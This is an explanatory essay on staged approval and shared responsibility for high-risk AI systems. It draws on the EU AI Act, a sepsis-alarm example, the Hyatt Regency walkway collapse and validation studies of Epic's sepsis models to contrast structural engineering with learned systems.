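# Staged approval and shared responsibility for deploying high-risk AI systems

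## Who builds, approves, runs and checks a high-risk AI system

A high-risk AI system is one whose failure can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Usually, one organisation builds the system, another uses it, and a regulator or committee must approve it. An outside firm may also check the builder's claims. Staged approval means giving permission in steps, so that the system is used in one place or for a few people before it is used everywhere. Shared responsibility means dividing duties among these organisations, along with financial liability and blame if the system hurts someone.

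The building trades have long dealt with both problems. A licensed engineer seals the structural drawings, a public official issues the permit, and an inspector checks the reinforcing steel before concrete covers it. If the building later cracks, an investigator can begin with the people who signed off on it. AI deployments involve similar parties, so the comparison is useful. But many AI systems are learned systems, meaning that their behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote, so they have no equivalent of the structural drawings for an engineer to seal.

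### What makes a system high-risk

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be (*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act). A rare failure can therefore matter as much as a common one if it is severe enough.

High-risk AI systems can cause physical harm, as when a surgical robot injures a patient, but they can also cause other kinds of harm. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists transport infrastructure and robot-assisted surgery as examples, along with software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. A CV-sorting tool can keep an applicant from getting a job, and an applicant who suspects unfair treatment may struggle to show it because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision.

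The Act defines "high-risk" more narrowly than everyday usage does. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, as it does for recruitment and credit scoring, or if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. To decide whether a system is a safety component, the Commission considers both its purpose and the consequences of its failure. In the Commission's example of a household gas appliance, an AI system that tunes combustion to save fuel has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. A system that schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. Failure includes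 missed detections, false alarms, loss of service, delays, and performance that drifts over time.

A safety component in a product that needs no outside assessment falls outside this part of the high-risk category, even if its failure could badly injure someone. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

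### The four roles

The *developer* (the AI Act's "provider") designs, trains and supplies the system. The *operator* (the Act's "deployer") uses it. In the Act, "operator" is a broader term that also covers providers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. The *approver* is whoever can permit or refuse the next step, whether a regulator or a committee inside the developer. The *auditor* is an outside party that checks claims about the system but usually cannot stop its deployment.

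| Role | In a building project | In an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Engineer of record, who designs the structure; contractor, who builds it | Company that designs, trains and supplies the system |
| Approver | Building official, who grants or refuses the permit | Regulator, or an internal committee with the power to refuse |
| Operator | Owner, who commissions the building; building manager, who runs it | Organisation that puts the system to use |
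| Auditor | Inspector, who checks the work | Outside firm that checks the developer's claims |

The roles in construction and AI don't match exactly. The engineer of record, the licensed engineer who seals a structural design and is personally responsible for it, often works for a different firm from the contractor, while an AI developer both designs and builds the system. A building inspector tends to have more power than an AI auditor, because a failed inspection can hold up the work, whereas an auditor can usually do little more than withhold a certificate or write a critical report. The owner of a new building is involved from the start of the design, but the operator of an AI system often buys a finished product and learns about it from the instructions.

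In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, argued that both developers and operators should be accountable for AI systems. Developers make the early decisions and know things about the model that others do not. Operators choose the setting, may retrain the model, and sometimes use it in ways that nobody intended. NTIA also wanted developers to tell operators the intended uses, and operators to report the actual effects back to developers. When NTIA asked for comments on AI accountability, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had proposed the simpler approach of looking mainly at operators, arguing that they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. NTIA's position seems right, at least for learned systems, because a hospital can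 rarely inspect the data behind a model it has bought, and the model's developer cannot see what happens on the ward.

One organisation can hold several roles. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto uses ChartWatch, a tool that warns staff when a ward patient may need intensive care. *Meet the St. Michael's Hospital doctors building an AI tool*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, reports that a member of the hospital's team led the tool's development, so the developer and the operator are largely the same. The article also cites a hospital study that found 26 per cent fewer unanticipated deaths on the general medicine ward. If the hospital ran that study itself, as the wording suggests, it built the tool, used it and measured the result, and a sceptic would want someone else to repeat the measurement.

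Under *Recital 83* of the AI Act, an organisation that acts in more than one role must meet the obligations of each. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that a business can be both provider and deployer of the same system, and that its role depends on the facts rather than the labels in the contract. *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, draws on the Commission's November 2026 guidelines on transparency, which define a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. The role does not depend on who has technical control. Those guidelines deal with chatbots and deepfakes, but the reasoning also applies to high-risk systems. A hospital that rents a model running on someone else's servers would still be its deployer, because the hospital chooses which wards use it and decides what staff do with the output.

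Duties are also divided within a single developer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a code for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different uses. The code requires these companies to assign four separate responsibilities for systemic risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Presumably they are separated so that the manager who owns a risk is not the only person vouching that it is under control.

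### A sepsis alarm

Suppose a software vendor trains a model to warn of sepsis, the body's overwhelming reaction to an infection, which can cause organ failure and death. The vendor sells the model to a hospital group with one large teaching hospital and several small community hospitals. A regulator has cleared the model for sale, and an auditor the vendor hired has certified the vendor's testing. The hospital group decides which wards will use the model, how sensitive to make the alarm, and who must come when it goes off. In the terms above, the vendor is the developer, the hospital group is the operator and the regulator is an approver.

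These parties are invented, but products of this kind exist. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a system from Bayesian Health that flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it. Each hour of delay in treatment can reduce survival by 8 per cent, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, are common in other conditions. At least 350,000 American adults who develop sepsis each year die during their hospital stay. CIDRAP also cites a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, in which sepsis patients were 18 per cent less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the tool's alerts. The FDA based its clearance on a finding that the device is "substantially equivalent"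 to one already on the market, which does not guarantee how well it will work on any particular ward.

TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* covers a study of a children's model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Across 166,943 emergency department visits at eight New York-based facilities, the model identified 36 per cent of the 189 sepsis cases, and only about 3 per cent of its alerts were correct. TechTarget also reports that children without an alert were free of sepsis 99 per cent of the time, but a model that never raised an alert would have done about as well on that measure, because sepsis occurred in roughly one visit in 880. The study also found that the model caught a smaller share of cases in smaller community hospitals, which is why the invented group includes hospitals of this kind.

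### Four meanings of responsibility

If the invented model misses a case and the patient dies, people will ask who was responsible, and they may mean different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the different senses of the word with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* recounts. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme into four senses, which in plain terms are having caused a harm, having had a task, owing compensation (or facing punishment), and deserving blame.

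Causing is the broadest of them. A party causes a harm if what it did was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm, even if it was not the only or main cause. Having a task means having the jobs and duties that go with a role, and a party can have those before anything goes wrong. Whether a party owes compensation depends on the law. In a negligence claim, the usual kind in common-law countries such as England and the United States, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. On Porter and colleagues' account, someone deserves blame only if they helped to cause the harm, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen what would follow, and fell short of a standard that others were entitled to expect.

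An AI system can be given a task and can cause harm, but it cannot owe compensation because no legal system treats it as a person. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot deserve blame either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Compensation and blame must therefore fall on people and institutions, though not always the same ones. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong itself.

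A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how the four senses can differ. A test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) analyses the accident report and the legal outcomes. The car's software kept reclassifying her, and with each change it lost the record of her path, so its warning came late. The safety driver, whose task was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was distracted. Uber had deactivated an automatic braking system, analysed the risks poorly and done too little to check that its drivers stayed alert. State and federal oversight was weak.

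All of this contributed to the death, and Ryan and colleagues' table also lists the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did as a cause. Far fewer parties faced consequences. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family without admitting liability. The regulator faced no consequences. Ryan and colleagues think the driver deserved some blame, but they also hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture. They are more hesitant about the poor risk analysis, which they mark only as a cause, because Uber's staff worked under heavy pressure and had reason not to speak up. Because of the plea and the settlement, no court tested Uber's civil liability, so the case is rather weak evidence of how the law would have assigned responsibility, though it is good evidence of who bore it in practice.

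Researchers call someone in the driver's position a "liability sink", meaning the last human in a long chain and often the easiest one to sue. Porter and colleagues see the same danger for clinicians who follow a wrong recommendation from an AI tool. In the sepsis example, the liability sink would be the night-shift doctor, who neither trained the model nor set its alarm's sensitivity.

### Stages and gates

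A *stage* is a period in which use is limited by place, number of users, permissions or time. A *gate* is the decision between two stages, which a named approver makes on stated evidence. The hospital group might begin with a silent stage, in which the model reads live patient records and logs warnings that clinicians don't see, so that staff can compare them with doctors' later diagnoses. Next, one ward might receive the alerts, then the whole teaching hospital, then the community hospitals. At each gate, the group's chief medical officer would review evidence such as the share of cases the model caught early and the number of false alarms per shift, then decide whether to widen the use, hold it where it is, or end it. The approver must be able to refuse, so a committee that only receives a report does not count as one. The auditor's certificate is not a gate either, though an approver may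 use it as evidence.

The case for staged approval is that, as NTIA notes, some systems should not go into use until someone independent has evaluated them, and no evaluation before use will find every risk. The regulator's clearance is one gate, but it comes before the model has been run on data from any of this hospital group's patients. Decisions at later gates can use evidence from the previous stage, as long as it comes from conditions like those in the next. Good results from the teaching hospital would not be enough to approve use in the community hospitals, because Epic's children's model did much worse in smaller emergency departments. The group would need a silent stage in the community hospitals too.

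## How structures fail and how engineers are held responsible

Structural engineers can rarely try out a design in stages, as a hospital can when it tests an alarm on one ward before extending it to the rest. A floor may have to carry its full load on the day the building opens, so the engineer has to show beforehand, mostly by calculation, that the structure will be strong enough. A mistake in that calculation can go unnoticed until the structure collapses.

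### Load, strength and the safety margin

Load is the force a structure has to carry. Engineers separate the dead load, which is the structure's own weight, from the live load, which is the weight of people, furniture and other things that come and go. Wind, snow and earthquakes add further loads. Strength, or capacity, is the most load a part can carry before it fails, and the safety margin is the amount by which strength exceeds the expected load. Engineers need a margin because they know neither the strength nor the load exactly. Steel varies in strength from batch to batch, builders may lay a floor thicker than the drawings show, and a crowd may gather where the designer expected a few people.

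A building code sets the loads that engineers must assume and how much stronger than those loads each part must be. Kansas City's code took its steel rules from a specification by the American Institute of Steel Construction. Two hotel walkways collapsed there in 1981, and the National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory, investigated. Its *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) gives 1.67 as the lowest factor of safety those rules allowed for the walkways, so a part that had to carry 10 tons in use needed the strength to hold at least 16.7 tons.

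### The reliability index

An engineer cannot work out how likely a failure is from the factor of safety alone, because the likelihood also depends on how much the strength and the load vary. To estimate the probability, engineers can treat both as random quantities. The strength R has a mean μR and a standard deviation σR, which measures its spread. The load S has a mean μS and a standard deviation σS. The part fails if the load exceeds the strength, that is, if M = R − S is negative.

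If R and S are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), M is normal too. Its mean is μR − μS. The variances of independent quantities add, even when we subtract one quantity from the other, so the standard deviation of M is √(σR² + σS²). The reliability index β is the number of these standard deviations between the average margin and zero:

β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

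The probability of failure is then Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x.

A steel connection might have a mean strength of 300 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force) with a standard deviation of 30, and carry a load with a mean of 150 kips and a standard deviation of 26. The average margin is then 150 kips, and its standard deviation is √(900 + 676), or about 39.7. Dividing the average margin by its standard deviation gives a β of about 3.8, which corresponds to a probability of failure of about 8 in 100,000. If the load's standard deviation were 40, β would drop to 3.0 and the probability of failure would rise to about 135 in 100,000, although the average strength would still be twice the average load.

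The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Nobody tests tens of thousands of identical connections, so the engineer has to guess the far ends of both curves from the middle. Strength and load may also not be independent. Heavy snow, for example, tends to come with cold, which makes some steels more brittle. With a correlation of −0.5, meaning that strength tends to be low when load is high, the connection in the example would fail about once in 1,000 cases. The formula also covers only one connection. If a structure had six such connections, any of which could bring it down, and they were independent, it would be nearly six times as likely to fail as a single connection.

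Above all, the formula leaves out design errors. Suppose one design in a hundred contained a mistake that halved the mean strength to 150 kips. Half of those designs would fail, raising the overall probability of failure to about 500 in 100,000, more than sixty times the calculated figure. The error rate is invented, but even one such mistake in a thousand designs would make failure about seven times as likely. In either case, most failures would come from mistakes, and a better estimate of how much steel varies would hardly change the total. The figure of 8 in 100,000 applies only to a connection that is designed correctly and built as drawn.

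### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell onto a crowded dance in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186, according to Judge Smith's 1988 Missouri Court of Appeals opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*. The hotel had been open for about a year.

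Three walkways crossed the hotel's atrium. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung separately to one side. In the engineers' drawings, six long steel rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one. At each of these two walkways, the rods passed through box beams, which were hollow beams made of two steel channels welded together. A nut and washer on each rod held the beam up from below, so each walkway passed its own weight directly to the rods.

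Havens Steel Company, which made the steelwork, proposed replacing the single long rods with two sets of shorter ones. A long rod would have needed screw threads far up its length, which workers could have damaged while lifting the walkways into place. In the new arrangement, six rods ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beams, and six more ran from those beams to the second-floor walkway. The force in the rods stayed the same, but the nuts under the fourth-floor beams now had to hold up both walkways. It was as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go of it to hold the upper one's legs, so that the upper person's grip had to support two people instead of one.

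The National Bureau of Standards built copies of the connections and loaded them until they failed. The table compares the upper connection in the two arrangements, with loads and capacities in kips.

| Fourth-floor connection | Single rods, as drawn | Two sets of rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Capacity needed to meet the code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Estimated average capacity | 20.5 | 18.6 |
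| Share of needed capacity | 60% | 27% |

The original drawing already violated the code. Its connection had a capacity of 20.5 kips, only just enough for the design load of 20.3, so there was no safety margin even before anyone changed the rods. The change then doubled the load on the connection. At the time of the collapse, the heaviest load on a connection was 21.4 kips, 31 per cent of the 68-kip capacity the code required. Later accounts, including a footnote in Smith's opinion, often put the capacity as built at about 30 or 31 per cent of the requirement, but the 31 per cent figure comes from this load.

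The dead load, the weight of the walkways themselves, made up 18.9 of those 21.4 kips. The investigators used a television crew's videotape to estimate that no more than about 63 people were on the two walkways. Those people added only 2.5 kips to the most heavily loaded connection. The connection's estimated average strength was 18.2 kips, so by the formula above, β was negative even with nobody on the walkways, and failure was more likely than not. The walkways may have stood for a year because the steel in the real beams was slightly thicker than in the test copies, which would make the strength estimate a little low.

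When one connection gave way, the others could not take over its load, and both walkways came down. The investigators found that neither the materials nor the workmanship played a significant role, and that the original single-rod design would have held that evening because no connection would have carried more than about 11.5 kips. The third-floor walkway, whose connections had about 53 per cent of the capacity they needed, stayed up.

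### The missing calculation

The hotel's structural engineers worked for G.C.E. International. Daniel Duncan was the project engineer, and Jack Gillum, the firm's president, put his seal on the structural drawings. Steel fabricators often design simple connections themselves using a standard manual. But Smith explained that the walkway connections needed an engineer's calculations because they carried concentrated loads and because the failure of any one could bring down a walkway.

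Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design them. His drawings did not indicate this and omitted the loads Havens would have needed. Havens thought the designs in the drawings were finished and based its own drawings on them. Each firm assumed the other had done the calculation. The city's codes office had also approved the plans.

Duncan then accepted the two-rod proposal without making the calculations needed to test it. The engineering firm WJE writes that the approval came by telephone, but an online chronology, *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, describes the calls between the two firms in early 1979 as disputed. Smith's opinion doesn't mention such a call, but it records that one of the architects asked Duncan about the new arrangement and that Duncan assured him it was sound. On appeal, the engineers argued that this conversation had been about appearance. The court found it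 hard to see why an architect would consult a structural engineer about appearance.

G.C.E. had another chance to catch the problem when Havens sent it the shop drawings, the detailed drawings from which a fabricator makes the parts. A G.C.E. technician asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan answered that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept." Duncan didn't review the fourth-floor connection, although G.C.E.'s written procedures called for a detailed check of every connection of that kind. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the shop drawings as reviewed.

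During construction, part of the atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. an additional fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to personally look at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel. WJE also mentions a report that a worker covering the walkways with drywall noticed a box beam bending.

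There were plenty of reviews, but they gave little protection because the people who signed or relied on them all trusted a calculation that nobody had made. A later reviewer could have stopped the project by calculating the load on the upper connection, and Smith noted that a meaningful review of the shop drawings might have kept the original errors from mattering.

### The seal and the licence

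STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* identifies Gillum as the engineer of record. Under Missouri law at the time, an engineer's seal had the same force as a signature. An engineer who sealed any of the plans became responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he attached a signed and sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. Sealing plans that neither he nor anyone under his immediate supervision had prepared was a misdemeanour. A company could practise engineering only if it put a registered engineer in charge of the work. Some proposals to license AI engineers would copy parts of this arrangement.

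Gillum testified that he could not accept responsibility for shop drawings prepared by Havens's employees, because he had no authority over them. It seems unfair to make people answer for work they cannot control, but Gillum could control whether the drawings were approved, because G.C.E. had a contractual duty to review them and could have refused approval. The court also rejected the defence that engineers customarily leave connections to fabricators. Missouri did not require fabricators' employees to hold engineering licences, so if an engineer of record could hand the task to them, there might be no licensed person responsible for the connections.

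The state's licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both men guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as conduct showing "conscious indifference to a professional duty." It also found Duncan guilty of misconduct because he had vouched for the two-rod connection without knowing whether it was safe. It held Gillum responsible for Duncan's failures and for sealing the drawings without making sure that someone had reviewed them. The board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate. The appeals court upheld the revocations in 1988 but struck out one finding of misconduct against Gillum because the board's complaint had not included that charge.

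The engineers' drawings had wrongly called for ordinary steel instead of high-strength steel in the rods. On appeal, they argued that this error had not caused the collapse, because the rods had not broken. Smith answered that the board was disciplining them for neglecting a duty and did not have to show that the neglect had caused any harm. They had breached that duty, at the latest, when their design went into the building with their approval, so the board could have acted even if the walkways had never fallen. Unlike a negligence claim, licensing lets the state act when an engineer has failed in a task but nobody has yet been hurt.

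Accounts differ on whether the engineers faced criminal charges. Some say they were acquitted, while EBSCO's reference article *Hyatt Regency walkway collapse* states that prosecutors never brought charges. Smith's opinion concerns only the licences. *Legacy of the Kansas City Hyatt Tragedy*, a retrospective published 20 years later, lists in its references a December 1983 headline, "Hotel disaster inquiry ends," and a 1985 one about the engineers being found "guilty" of negligence. "Guilty" presumably refers to the licensing case, which may explain some of the confusion. EBSCO's version seems more likely to me than an acquittal, but neither headline settles the question.

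Prosecutors also need stronger proof than licensing boards do. ENR's *No Grand Jury Indictment in 2019 Hard Rock Hotel Construction Collapse* reports that a grand jury declined to indict anyone over the New Orleans collapse, which killed three men. The district attorney explained that criminal negligence carries "a much higher burden" than civil negligence.

The Hyatt victims and their families received at least $140 million in compensation, although every defendant denied liability. Since then, people suing engineers have cited the Duncan case to argue that a seal alone creates a duty to the injured, according to *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*, a legal reference text. Smith's opinion gives them only limited help because it distinguishes professional discipline from a civil negligence claim.

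### Peer review and site inspection

In a peer review, an engineer who did not work on the design checks it. In a site inspection, an inspector checks that the builders are following the drawings. An inspector at the Hyatt could have confirmed that every nut and washer was in place and still have approved a connection with about a quarter of the strength it needed. A peer reviewer who repeated the calculations would have found the weak connection in the original drawings, but would have had to check the design again after Havens changed the rods to catch the doubled load.

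After the collapse, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted a policy that makes structural engineers ultimately responsible for reviewing fabricators' shop drawings. Kansas City doubled the staff of its codes office and assigned a single engineer to review all aspects of each building. According to WJE, the disaster profoundly affected how American engineers and fabricators divide their responsibilities.

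These safeguards depend on someone making sure the checks take place. Tara Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, described a recent failure in a 2026 column, *Confidence beyond Competence*. A city ordered residents out of a newly opened apartment building after a licensing board found undersized or underreinforced concrete columns throughout the structure. Even a mild or moderate earthquake might have caused a catastrophic failure. The engineer's previous concrete residential buildings had been no more than two storeys tall. The law required an independent peer review, and he claimed to have obtained one, but he later admitted the necessary reviews "just never happened." He had also made too few site visits.

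The problem came to light because an unidentified source contacted another local engineer, who suspected that the designer had copied his firm's drawings for a much smaller building. When the designer dismissed his concerns, the other engineer complained to the licensing board, which eventually revoked the designer's licence. The designer's business partner also lost his licence. Hoke also points to the developer, whose hurry may have encouraged the designer to skip checks, and to the city, whose inspectors missed the defects and never confirmed that the peer review had taken place. If the city had asked for the reviewer's signed report before anyone moved in, it would probably have found the gap in the review. Whether inspectors are liable to the people they fail to protect is a separate legal question.

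In *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority* (2023), Andrew Lawrence, a director at the engineering firm Arup, argues that formal reviews are "very unlikely to catch all the mistakes" in a design. He puts more trust in design teams that question their own work and ask outsiders for advice. The Hyatt case supports his view, since the engineers had review procedures and ignored them. The apartment building case better supports formal review, because a competent outsider would very likely have noticed that columns throughout the building were too small. Lawrence does see value in signing a drawing by hand or sending calculations to an independent checker, because both can make engineers feel accountable.

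### Why collapses are rare, and whether errors are rising

Lawrence credits rigorous building codes with practically eliminating collapses in most developed countries during the twentieth century. Codes let engineers use what others learned from earlier failures. In 1968 a gas explosion on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block in East London, brought down part of the building. *Recurring Structural Failures* (Cohen, 2018) recounts how Britain and New York City both changed their rules in 1970 to keep local damage from spreading through a structure. Such lessons apply widely because steel and concrete follow the same physics in every building.

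Safety margins also help keep collapses rare, but they can hide mistakes. A part with only 60 per cent of its required strength may stand for decades if it never has to carry its full design load. A low number of collapses is therefore weak evidence that engineers make few errors.

Lawrence believes that design errors are increasing around the world. He bases this on confidential industry reports and legal claims and gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge the size of the increase or rule out that people are simply reporting more errors. His explanations are plausible. Engineers are designing large timber buildings under codes written when timber structures were smaller and simpler. When they add storeys to an existing building, they may allow for the extra weight but forget the much larger increase in wind load. Software also lets them go straight to detailed models that are almost impossible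 to check, without first working out roughly how the structure should behave.

Cohen, a forensic engineer, worries that the profession keeps repeating old mistakes. In one of her cases, high-strength steel rods in a marine structure broke soon after installation in the early 2000s because galvanising had made the hard steel brittle. An industry standard had included a warning about this danger since 1974. The legal file was sealed, so she had to disguise the people and the location when she published the case. She argues that investigators usually stop at the technical cause and seldom ask why the designers didn't know better.

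Lawrence similarly complains that structural engineers usually keep their errors confidential, for legal reasons or to protect their reputations, whereas aerospace companies have become much safer by sharing theirs. An engineer can therefore repeat the same mistake for years and still build up an impressive list of completed buildings.

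## How learned systems fail differently

After the Hyatt Regency collapse, investigators could compare the load each walkway connection could carry with the load the building code required. Someone investigating why a model missed a case of sepsis can't make a similar comparison, because nobody specified what score the patient should have received. The model gave the patient a low score, and the computer calculated that score correctly.

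### Random and systematic faults

Nobody can predict exactly when a random hardware fault, such as a worn-out bearing, will stop a pump. But a manufacturer that has run thousands of the same pump knows roughly how often this happens and can use that rate to estimate the risk for the next one. A systematic fault is a mistake in the design, so every copy has it and a new replacement is no better than the original. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly use the same piece of memory at the same time. She cites a car-safety standard under which such a fault can be eliminated only by changing the design, the documentation or whatever else produced it.

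Spares protect against random faults. If two pumps are each down one day in 1,000 and fail independently, both will be down only one day in a million. But if a program has a mistake that an unusual reading triggers one day in 1,000, a second copy given the same reading will fail on the same day.

Khlaaf objects when AI researchers borrow hardware methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list a system's parts and ask how each might fail. These methods assume that parts fail at random, at rates someone has measured. A model has no failure rate of its own. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, treats the rate as the probability of meeting an input on which the model breaks its safety requirements. In simplified form:

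failure rate = Σ P(i) × F(i)

The sum runs over all possible inputs i. P(i) is the probability that input i turns up, and F(i) is 1 if the model fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. P depends on where the operator uses the model, so the same model can have different failure rates in different places. Suppose a model misses 10 per cent of sepsis cases in patients with a fever and 50 per cent in patients without one. In a hospital where 90 per cent of sepsis patients have a fever, it misses 14 per cent of cases. Where only 40 per cent have a fever, it misses 34 per cent. A pump also wears faster in heat or dirt, but an engineer can measure those few conditions. Burton points out that nobody can fully know P for something as complicated as road traffic, so any failure rate for a self-driving car is an approximation.

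Burton also describes failures in which the hardware works and the program has no bug, but the trained model does badly on certain inputs because the training data were unsuitable or the surroundings have changed. These behave like systematic faults, since every copy has the same weakness. Some models, including most chatbots, generate text partly at random, so the same question may get a dangerous answer only once in fifty tries. Although this looks like a random fault, replacing the copy wouldn't help, because the new one would give the dangerous answer just as often.

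### No complete specification to check against

A building inspector can check the finished work against a drawing. Developers tend to use machine learning for tasks where nobody can write an equivalent specification. Burton describes training data as taking the place of a detailed specification, and he thinks that listing the correct output for every input is feasible only for the most trivial tasks. To specify even "detect a pedestrian in the road", someone has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, from how far away the car must detect one, how much of the body can be hidden behind a parked van, and how many mistakes in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

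A reviewer can read the instructions in ordinary software. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a group mostly from aerospace, rail and car companies, notes that data rather than instructions largely determine what a learned component does. Reading a million patient records would not tell a reviewer how a model trained on them will score the next patient.

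Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the safety engineering of systems such as aircraft flight controls into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, set safety requirements, check that these cover the hazards, specify how the system will work, verify what they have built, and assemble all of this into an argument that the system is safe. Learned systems cause difficulty at the specification and verification steps because nobody has strong knowledge of how the model will operate in a particular case. With general-purpose models, the earlier steps are also hard because the developer doesn't know where customers will use the model.

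A partial specification is still possible. Burton proposes a contract in which the output must meet certain guarantees whenever the inputs meet certain assumptions. For a sepsis alarm, the assumption might be an adult patient with a recent blood count, and the guarantee might be a warning in at least 60 per cent of sepsis cases. A hospital can test whether the alarm meets that guarantee, but it would still not know in advance which patients the alarm would miss.

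### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known test of a sepsis alarm shows how much test results depend on the definition of the outcome. Epic Systems released its first sepsis model for adults in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test that looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers compared these scores with later evidence of who had developed sepsis, leaving out alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in.

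Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, about two in three. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. An alert is most useful for patients whose treatment would otherwise come late, and the model identified only 183 of these.

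A common score for such models is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to identify cases, although hospitals bill differently, and had dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported at the time that Epic disputed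 the study.

Those figures are out of date, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. With the alarm set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That is roughly double the old share, but even at the best site about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so the study can't show how it performs untuned. It was also not designed to show whether using the model saves lives.

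### Accidental cues in the data

Training adjusts a model to minimize its average error on past examples. A diagnostic model can therefore learn any pattern that reduces this error, even one unrelated to the illness it is meant to detect. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, warns that complex models pick up quirks of the training data and may fail when those quirks are absent in use.

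Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as one of its predictors. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. A model like this can look accurate on past records, because patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, but it may be worthless as an early warning. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

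Wong and colleagues checked the second version for this weakness. They counted only the scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (all signs that someone suspected sepsis). The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, which suggests that most of the second version's accuracy doesn't depend on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

Varshney recommends using models that people can interpret and leaving out inputs that have no causal connection to the outcome. Both measures may reduce accuracy somewhat on test data with the same quirks as the training data, so a developer competing on published scores has a reason to skip them. Structural engineers have less to worry about here because a steel connection cannot pass a load test for an irrelevant reason.

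### Distribution shift

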